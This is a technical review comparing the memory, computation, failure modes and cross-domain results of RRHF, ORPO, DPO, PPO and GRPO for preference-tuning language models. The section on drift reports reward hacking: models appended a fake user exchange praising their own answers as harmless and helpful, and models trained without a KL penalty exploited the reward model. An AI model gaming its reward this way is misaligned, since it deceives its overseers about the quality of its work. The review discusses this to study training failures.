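RRHF and ORPO need at most half the memory of PPO if PPO trains a separate value model. Compared with DPO, ORPO saves only about a tenth of the memory and a fifth to a quarter of the computation in each pass through the data. It can save more by skipping the SFT stage, but the version of ORPO that matched DPO in 2026 still used that stage. RRHF and ORPO also need ranked answers before training starts, and generating them for RRHF took as long as the training.

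### Counting models and memory

A model in training takes up eight times as much memory as a frozen one. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on memory use, gives the usual count of 16 bytes per parameter for training that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The weights take 2 bytes and their gradients another 2. Adam, the standard optimiser, uses the other 12 bytes to store a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages that set the size of each update. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for its weights.

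A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 GB of memory when frozen and 112 GB in training. The table assumes that every model a method uses has 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Weights | Gradients | Optimiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 56 GB | 28 GB | 168 GB | 252 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 28 GB | 14 GB | 84 GB | 126 GB |
| RRHF, reward model loaded | 1 | 1 | 28 GB | 14 GB | 84 GB | 126 GB |
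| RRHF, answers already scored | 1 | 0 | 14 GB | 14 GB | 84 GB | 112 GB |
| ORPO | 1 | 0 | 14 GB | 14 GB | 84 GB | 112 GB |

PPO's value model accounts for most of the difference, because PPO trains it alongside the policy. Yuan and colleagues mention that a "value head", a small extra layer on the policy, can replace the value model. PPO then needs about 140 GB, only 28 GB more than ORPO. Comparing four models with one therefore exaggerates the saving for some PPO set-ups.

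Training even one 7B model takes more memory than a single 80 GB chip has. Hong and colleagues trained their 7B models on four Nvidia A100s, with software that splits the model between them. At 16 bytes per parameter, each chip would hold 28 GB, plus the activations, the intermediate results kept for computing gradients. Activations take more memory when answers are longer or more numerous, and can take up more than the model does.

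Many users avoid most of this memory use with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For a model with about 4 billion parameters, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates that LoRA cuts the memory for the model and the data structures used to train it from 69.4 to 18.6 GiB. LoRA also weakens the case for removing DPO's reference model, because the original weights stay in memory and can serve as the reference when the added matrices are switched off.

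At least one method needs less memory than ORPO. In the experiments in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), the paper's own method ran on a 24 GB graphics card, while DPO and ORPO needed more memory and ran on a 40 GB A100.

### Does ORPO halve the computation?

Hong and colleagues write that ORPO needs half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. A forward pass runs a model over a text once to get the probabilities of its tokens. DPO runs two models on each of two responses, which takes four passes. ORPO uses only one model, so it needs two.

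The count is correct, but it leaves out the backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Only the model being trained needs a backward pass. The usual estimate, which *SOPO* (2026) also uses, is that a model with N parameters takes 2ND operations for a forward pass on D tokens and 6ND for a forward and backward pass together. If both responses have the same length, DPO takes 2 × (6ND + 2ND) = 16ND operations per pair and ORPO takes 2 × 6ND = 12ND, so ORPO saves 25% of the computation rather than half.

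Meng and colleagues measured something close to this. On eight Nvidia H100 chips, SimPO, which also works without a reference model, took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than DPO. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) reports peak memory for the same set-up of 77 GB per chip for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO. The difference totals 64 GB across the eight chips, but a single frozen copy of this 8B model takes only 16 GB. The other 48 GB presumably came from duplicate copies or from temporary results of the reference model's passes.

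DPO can avoid the extra memory too. The reference model and the responses never change, so the software can compute the reference probabilities before training and then unload the model. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO would then be as memory-efficient as SimPO, but say that this was not standard practice. Later that year, *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, described precomputing these probabilities to train a 70B model with DPO. The reference model would otherwise have taken 140 GB of memory during training. In a test on Llama 3.1, the training losses were nearly identical to those of ordinary DPO.

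DPO needs only one number per response from the reference model, so storing the numbers for 61,000 pairs takes about half a megabyte at 4 bytes each. Storing them saves time if training makes several passes, because the reference model runs only once. Over three passes, DPO would then take 40ND operations per pair and ORPO 36ND, which is 10% fewer.

The Tulu 3 team lowered the peak memory of DPO training by running the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately. Standard DPO software runs them together, which doubles the batch. Common ORPO software does the same, so the saving would apply equally to ORPO.

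### What skipping the SFT stage saves

ORPO's larger potential saving comes from merging two stages into one. One pass of SFT on the chosen responses takes 6ND operations per pair, which gives the following totals:

| Procedure | Operations per pair |
|---|---|
| ORPO, one pass | 12ND |
| SFT, then ORPO | 18ND |
| SFT, then DPO | 22ND |
| ORPO, two passes | 24ND |

With one pass per stage, ORPO alone takes 45% less computation than SFT followed by DPO. Real training times suggest these estimates are reasonable. The formula predicts that DPO takes 2.7 times as long as SFT on the same prompts. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a three-pass run with LoRA on one H100 took an estimated 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO, a ratio of 3.0.

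The saving disappears if ORPO needs more passes to learn the task. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained one-stage ORPO for two passes, which takes slightly more computation than one pass each of SFT and DPO. Hong and colleagues trained their small models with ORPO for up to ten passes, which takes up to 120ND operations per pair, while one pass of SFT and three of DPO would have taken 54ND.

Mistral-ORPO is the most favorable example for single-stage training. Assuming all texts were equally long, training the DPO-based Zephyr took five to six times as much computation as training Mistral-ORPO. Most of the difference comes from Zephyr's extra data and extra passes, and only a small part comes from the reference model.

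### RRHF's sampling and training times

RRHF saves computation mainly by generating its answers in advance. Yuan and colleagues used eight 80 GB A100s for their 7B models. Sampling four answers to each prompt took 4 to 6 hours and training took another 4 to 6, for a total of 64 to 96 GPU-hours. The online version took about 30 hours, or about 240 GPU-hours.

Online training is slower partly because the model has to write each answer one token at a time, whereas it can process a finished answer all at once. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the slowdown to constant switching between writing answers and training. Their figures come from short texts, with sampled answers of at most 128 tokens. Longer answers would take more time with either version.

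Fixed answers also save computation across runs, which these times don't include. A team trying several learning rates can reuse the same scored answers in every run, whereas PPO and online RRHF have to generate new ones each time.

However, an RRHF training step with six answers per prompt takes about six times as much computation as SFT on the best answer alone. The ranking loss compares all six answers, so the software normally keeps their activations in memory together. Yuan and colleagues list this as a limitation, since RRHF uses more GPU memory per prompt than PPO, and they fitted only one prompt at a time on each GPU. RRHF is simple mainly in its code, which adds about 30 lines to an ordinary SFT script.

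### What the methods still require

Training with fewer models still requires pairs or rankings, and the 20% saving excludes the work of producing them, whether people, a reward model or a stronger chatbot does it. In the SimPO study's Instruct settings, building the pairs meant generating about 300,000 answers and scoring them all with another model.

The answers also have to be good enough for the model to imitate, so a team without good ones has to pay for a stronger model or human writers to produce them.

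Tuning can take more computation than the reference model does. Trying every combination of the settings in the SimPO study's search would take 16 runs for ORPO and 12 for DPO. ORPO uses 12ND operations per pair and DPO uses 16ND, so the two searches take the same amount of computation. If DPO's runs share reference probabilities that are stored once, its search takes about 23% less computation than ORPO's.

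Good settings for one use of ORPO may not suit another. Hong and colleagues trained base models with a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. Meng and colleagues applied ORPO to models that had already gone through SFT, and searched learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, 8 to 27 times lower. In preliminary experiments, they also tried three batch sizes and one to three passes through the data, and found that a batch size of 128 and a single pass generally worked best for all the methods.

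### How GRPO changed the comparison

By 2026, PPO was no longer the obvious reinforcement learning method to compare with. Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). GRPO removes the value model, which uses the most computation of PPO's three helper models.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

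Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

RRHF also compares answers to the same prompt, but GRPO uses the size of the rewards and keeps generating new answers.

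The standard GRPO formula, shown in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), still has a KL penalty and so needs a reference model. A 7B model and its reference take 126 GB of memory, the same as in DPO. A learned reward model adds 14 GB, but maths and programming tasks often don't need one because software can check the answers. GRPO therefore saves most of the memory that ORPO saves over four-model PPO, while still using reinforcement learning.

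GRPO still spends computation on generating answers. In *SOPO*'s GRPO baseline, generation accounted for 45% of all operations, and the run trained on only about 41% of the text it generated. A group in which every answer gets the same reward contributes nothing to GRPO's training except through the KL penalty, so many implementations discard such groups. The baseline run took 286 GPU-hours on Nvidia A800s. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* used four H100s for GRPO but only one for SFT or DPO.

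*SLEA-RL* (2026) notes that modern software can generate a group of answers in parallel in about the time it takes to generate one. This requires enough hardware. In a small test in *OR Else* (2026), GRPO took longer than PPO, partly because it generated two answers per prompt and repeatedly moved the reward model between the CPU and GPU. The test had only one run per method, but it shows that removing the value model doesn't guarantee faster training.

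### Support in training libraries

ORPO is still easy to find in software, but it is no longer a priority. *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's March announcement of a major release of its TRL library, lists SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and the related method RLOO as stable. ORPO and PPO are experimental, so their interfaces may change without the guarantees that cover the stable methods. Hugging Face promotes methods based on how heavily people use them and how much work they take to maintain, so the label isn't a judgment of ORPO's quality. The next candidates for promotion include KTO and several distillation methods, but not ORPO.

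The change affects old code. An earlier Hugging Face example imports the ORPO trainer from the main package, while the new one imports it from `trl.experimental.orpo`.

The announcement also compares nine training libraries. It lists ORPO for only two, TRL and LLaMA-Factory (which relies on TRL for it), and GRPO or something close to it for six. EasyDeL, which is not in the comparison, has its own ORPO trainer. The example script in EasyDeL's *Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) Trainer* starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the older TRL example from a Qwen2 Instruct model. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, so neither example uses ORPO as the single-stage method that Hong and colleagues designed.

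The documentation for Hugging Face's *TRL* lists no trainer for RRHF. Anyone who wants to use the method has to adapt the code that Yuan and colleagues released or add the ranking loss to an SFT script.

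## How do the methods fail, and do their gains carry over to other tasks?

RRHF and ORPO save memory by dropping the reference model, but they also lose the KL penalty that limits how far PPO can move a model from its starting point. They rely mainly on imitation to keep good answers probable, which works less well when the preference term has a large weight. Both methods also reproduce mistakes in the preference data. ORPO's gains have carried over unevenly to new kinds of text.

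### What limits drift without a KL penalty

A KL penalty applies to whatever the model writes. The imitation term in RRHF and ORPO only keeps the best or chosen training responses probable, so it doesn't directly limit changes in how the model answers other prompts.

Fixed training answers also limit drift, but they don't guarantee fluent text. Yuan and colleagues measured the perplexity of their models' answers with a version of GPT-2. After RRHF training on diverse beam-search samples, perplexity barely changed for Alpaca (14.3 to 14.8) but rose from 20.8 to 67.1 for LLaMA, slightly above the 63.8 of the online version that produced empty answers. The researchers suggest LLaMA was affected more because it had no instruction training. The samples also mattered, since LLaMA's perplexity was only 17.0 after training on ordinary beam-search samples.

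Models trained on their own new answers also exploited the reward model in a cruder way. After answering, they often added an invented exchange in which the assistant asked whether its response was harmless and helpful, and the user said it was. Yuan and colleagues had to cut this text before scoring the answers. They warn that this kind of exploitation can occur in both the iterated and online versions.

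A small learning rate can slow drift, but the original RRHF experiments didn't use one. Their peak rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice ORPO's rate on 7B models and 20 times the highest rate in the SimPO study's search. RRHF may tolerate a higher rate because its ranking loss stops pushing two answers apart once they are in the right order.

### How both answers can become less likely

A loss that depends only on the gap between two responses' log-probabilities can fall while both responses become less probable. For example, training might lower the average log-probability per token of the chosen response from −1.0 to −1.5, and that of the rejected response from −0.8 to −2.5. The model would then rank the pair correctly, but the typical probability of a token in the chosen response would have dropped from 0.37 to 0.22.

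| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap only, −log σ(s_c − s_r) | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| RRHF with averaged imitation | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| ORPO, λ = 1.0 | 1.88 | 1.77 |

The gap-only loss falls by more than half. The model uses the same parameters for both responses, so lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower the probability of the chosen one. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

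RRHF's loss and ORPO's loss at λ = 0.1 both rise, because the imitation term increases by 0.5 as the chosen response becomes less probable. At λ = 1.0, the improvement in ranking outweighs that increase, and ORPO's loss falls. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' λ experiment on Mistral, in which chosen responses became less probable only at the highest setting.

The imitation term also limits how far the chosen response's average log-probability can fall. The preference term can't be negative, so the imitation loss can't exceed the total loss. If training lowers ORPO's loss on this pair from 1.09, the chosen response's average log-probability can't end below −1.09. The limit is −1.20 for RRHF and −1.88 for ORPO with λ = 1.0. However, training lowers the average loss over many pairs, so the chosen response in a single pair can still fall below its limit.

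Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, built a preference loss around this problem. It has an imitation term with a weight of 0.1, and a ranking term that stops once the chosen response leads by 1.5 in average log-probability. A third term protects the rejected response. For each of its tokens, with probability p, the penalty is

0.1 × [softplus(−log p − 1.25)]^2.5, where softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ)

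The penalty is about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.5 and 2.1 for one with probability 0.01. It is meant to keep training from suppressing ordinary words and correct reasoning just because they appear in a rejected response, a protection that ORPO lacks.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback, then compared preference methods on the rest. For Arena-Hard, they used answers from Gemma 3's 4B chat model as the baseline.

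| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

They attribute SimPO's poor results, especially the collapse to 0.7, to falling probabilities of good answers. But they infer this from benchmark scores rather than log-probabilities during training. They also used the same SimPO settings for all three models, although its results depend heavily on tuning. DPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, yet DPO improved on SFT in five of the six comparisons.

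The test with parts of SLIME removed is more informative. On Gemma, removing the imitation term lowered MT-Bench from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop of any change, and removing the protection for rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74. The first result seems to contradict the SimPO study, in which adding an imitation loss lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points. The models, benchmarks and losses all differed, so it isn't clear when imitation helps after an SFT stage, but keeping chosen responses probable doesn't by itself produce better chat scores.

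### What happens to reference-free training online

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) examined what happens when a reference-free objective moves from fixed data to online training. They derived SimPO, without its length normalisation and margin, from an objective that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Mao and colleagues derived RRHF's ranking loss from the same objective.

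Çağatan and Akgün then trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters directly on this objective. The models summarised Reddit posts, a reward model scored the summaries, and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method without a value model, updated the models. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three soon began to exploit the reward model. Training with a KL penalty was stable at the same learning rate.

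Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the 1B and 6.9B models. The 1B model did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus wasn't what stabilised it. The 2.8B model failed to beat its SFT starting point even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Each configuration had only one run, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst.

The KL penalty grows when the model starts writing text that is improbable under the reference model, which pulls the model back. The entropy bonus can instead reward further drift, because it grows when the model gives its own answers lower probabilities. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when an answer's average log-probability falls from −1 to −3. Reversing the sign of the bonus stopped the 1B model from exploiting the reward model at the higher rate, but the 2.8B model still failed.

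These experiments didn't include RRHF or ORPO, and their objective had no imitation term. They bear most directly on online RRHF, which failed in a similar way until Yuan and colleagues added a KL penalty. They are weak evidence against RRHF or ORPO with fixed data. Çağatan and Akgün think SimPO works offline because the data and the target margin limit what training can do. On their 1B model, the reference model's part of the DPO loss stayed within a narrow range, much like a fixed margin. But they saw extreme falls in likelihood even offline when they combined large margins with high learning rates.

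### How varied are ORPO's answers?

Hong and colleagues tested whether ORPO makes a model's answers more alike. They sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts and used Google's Gemini Pro to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The cosine similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when the answers have less in common.

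To measure how alike repeated answers are, the paper takes five answers to each prompt, averages the similarities of the ten pairs they form, and then averages over prompts. A second measure takes one answer from each prompt and averages the similarities between them. The paper's printed formula would give a quarter of the average, which is at most 0.25. The reported values are higher than that, so they must be ordinary averages.

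| Model | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2, SFT then DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama 2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

Models trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to the same prompt than models trained with DPO, but less similar answers to different prompts. Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to each instruction.

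This is hard to judge because the DPO baselines did badly on both Phi-2 and Llama 2 in the paper's AlpacaEval tests, and incoherent answers can differ from one another without being usefully varied. On Llama 2, the difference for repeated answers to the same prompt was also only 0.012.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later found the opposite order in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles. They defined semantic diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. ORPO's summaries were less diverse (0.32) than SFT's (0.46), but more diverse than DPO's (0.24). The two studies used different embedding models, so the order of the methods can be compared but the values can't.

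### From Reddit posts to news articles

Karouzos and colleagues mainly set out to test whether preference training carries over to a different kind of text. In the summarisation test, the models learned from human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then summarised news articles as well as Reddit posts. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. The table shows the resulting win rates for methods trained only on Reddit data.

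| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| ORPO, weaker run | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| ORPO, stronger run | 64.2 | 47.6 | 16.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

One of the two ORPO runs followed a separate SFT stage, and the other did not. The weaker run did no better than SFT on news, and even the stronger run was more than ten points behind DPO, PPO and GRPO.

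Karouzos and colleagues take large gaps as a sign that training on fixed preferences fits a model too closely to its original domain. But the gap alone is a poor guide to which model to use. DPO had the largest gap in the table, yet its news summaries were far better than ORPO's. PPO's gap was negative partly because training made its Reddit summaries worse. The study tested ORPO only at λ = 0.1, where the preference term has little influence, which may explain why ORPO stayed so close to SFT.

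Examples from the new domain helped much more than the choice of loss. When SFT included news summaries before ORPO trained on the Reddit comparisons, ORPO's win rate on news rose to about 57%. It reached 82.4% when ORPO trained on pairs of news summaries, with those written by Llama 3.3 70B as the chosen responses and the original human ones as the rejected responses. A tenth of these pairs gave 82.6%. But SFT on the Llama summaries reached 83.4%, so ORPO's preference term gave no improvement over SFT.

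This training made the summaries less varied. Semantic diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. Many summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses" whatever the subject.

In a second test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on engineering advice from Reddit and tested them on cooking questions. Each method's win rate was similar on both subjects. However, the models often answered cooking questions like engineers, and the judge still counted those answers as helpful. When they told the judge to consider whether the style suited a cooking forum, the SFT and DPO models trained only on engineering lost three to four points. The researchers didn't repeat this check for ORPO.

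### Classifying mental health interviews

In *From Baselines to Preferences*, Arcan (2026) tested ORPO on a task with a correct label instead of a preferred style. The models read transcripts from a collection of 189 clinical-style interviews and predicted one of four labels covering anxiety and depression. These were screening labels that Arcan constructed from the data, not diagnoses.

The main score, macro-F1, balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and weights all labels equally, while weighted F1 gives common labels more weight. The last two columns show macro-F1 for detecting anxiety and depression separately. BERT is a small language model from 2018, and XGBoost uses decision trees.

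| Method | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.338 | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| BERT, tuned | 0.352 | 0.664 | 0.720 | 0.704 |
| SFT with QLoRA | 0.340 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| ORPO | 0.318 | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.670 |
| ORPO, rebalanced | 0.380 | 0.597 | 0.637 | 0.653 |
| DPO, rebalanced | 0.349 | 0.537 | 0.598 | 0.593 |
| KTO, rebalanced | 0.120 | 0.152 | 0.250 | 0.281 |

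Rebalancing the training data so that common labels dominated less gave ORPO the highest macro-F1. The rebalancing improved results on rare labels but made them somewhat worse on common ones, and ORPO still scored below BERT on the other three measures. KTO's scores are exactly those of a model that always predicts the same label.

ORPO's lead on macro-F1 also disappears when runs are averaged. The table shows each method's best run by macro-F1, but rebalanced ORPO averaged 0.329 over its four runs, while tuned BERT averaged 0.337 over the four text lengths used to compare the methods. The results support Arcan's conclusion that ORPO was the most reliable preference method on this task, but they don't show that it is a better choice than a much smaller classifier.

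### Harmful requests

Karouzos and colleagues also measured safety, using pairs of responses to harmful requests. Annotators had marked the safer response in each pair. The models trained on requests about cybercrime, and the test added requests about violence and physical harm. The score is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

| Olmo 3 7B | Cybercrime | Violence and physical harm |
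|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.9 | 48.2 |
| ORPO, four runs | 46–48 | 39–43 |
| DPO without SFT | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| KTO without SFT | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| ORPO on a larger model's safe answers | 99.4 | 96.3 |

Training with ORPO on the human comparisons made Olmo somewhat safer on cybercrime but less safe on violence. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety score on violence from 32.9% to about 47% in most runs, but more than half the responses were still unsafe.

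The labels may partly explain this. The annotators judged which response in each pair was safer, so the chosen response could still be harmful, and ORPO would learn to imitate it. In the last row, the chosen responses came from a 70B model instructed to decline harmful requests and offer safe alternatives, and nearly all of ORPO's responses passed. The moderation score doesn't measure whether a model also refuses harmless requests.

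### Errors and biases in the rankings

RRHF and ORPO train a model to favor higher-ranked responses, so the model also learns the mistakes and biases of the people or models that ranked them. RLHF has the same weakness, because its reward model learns from the same kind of judgments. Using many comparisons reduces the effect of random errors but not of consistent biases.

Imitation adds a further risk, because a labeling error can make the model imitate a worse response. In the earlier worked example, ORPO with λ = 0.1 pulls the chosen response up with a strength of 1.09. If an annotator had swapped the labels, it would pull the worse response up almost as strongly, at 1.08. In RRHF, an error at the top of the ranking matters most, because the model imitates only the top-rated response.

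Adding up ratings for different goals can also rank a harmful answer first. Wombat's ranking used the total of ChatGPT's four ratings, only one of which was for safety. A fluent, accurate answer to a dangerous question could get 1 for safety and 5 for everything else, totaling 16. A refusal with 5 for safety and 2, 3 and 4 for the rest would total 14, so RRHF would train the model to imitate the dangerous answer.

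A model can copy the style of a rater or teacher as well as their judgments. In Karouzos and colleagues' news experiment, the "article discusses" template appeared in 10.5% of the larger model's summaries and about 10% of summaries by models trained on them, but in only about 0.2% of the human summaries.

Someone could also choose harmful rankings on purpose. Yuan and colleagues warn that RRHF can align a model with "any preferences", including sexual and criminal ones, and they discourage using it that way. They didn't test whether a model learns harmful preferences as easily as helpful ones, but the loss works the same way for both.
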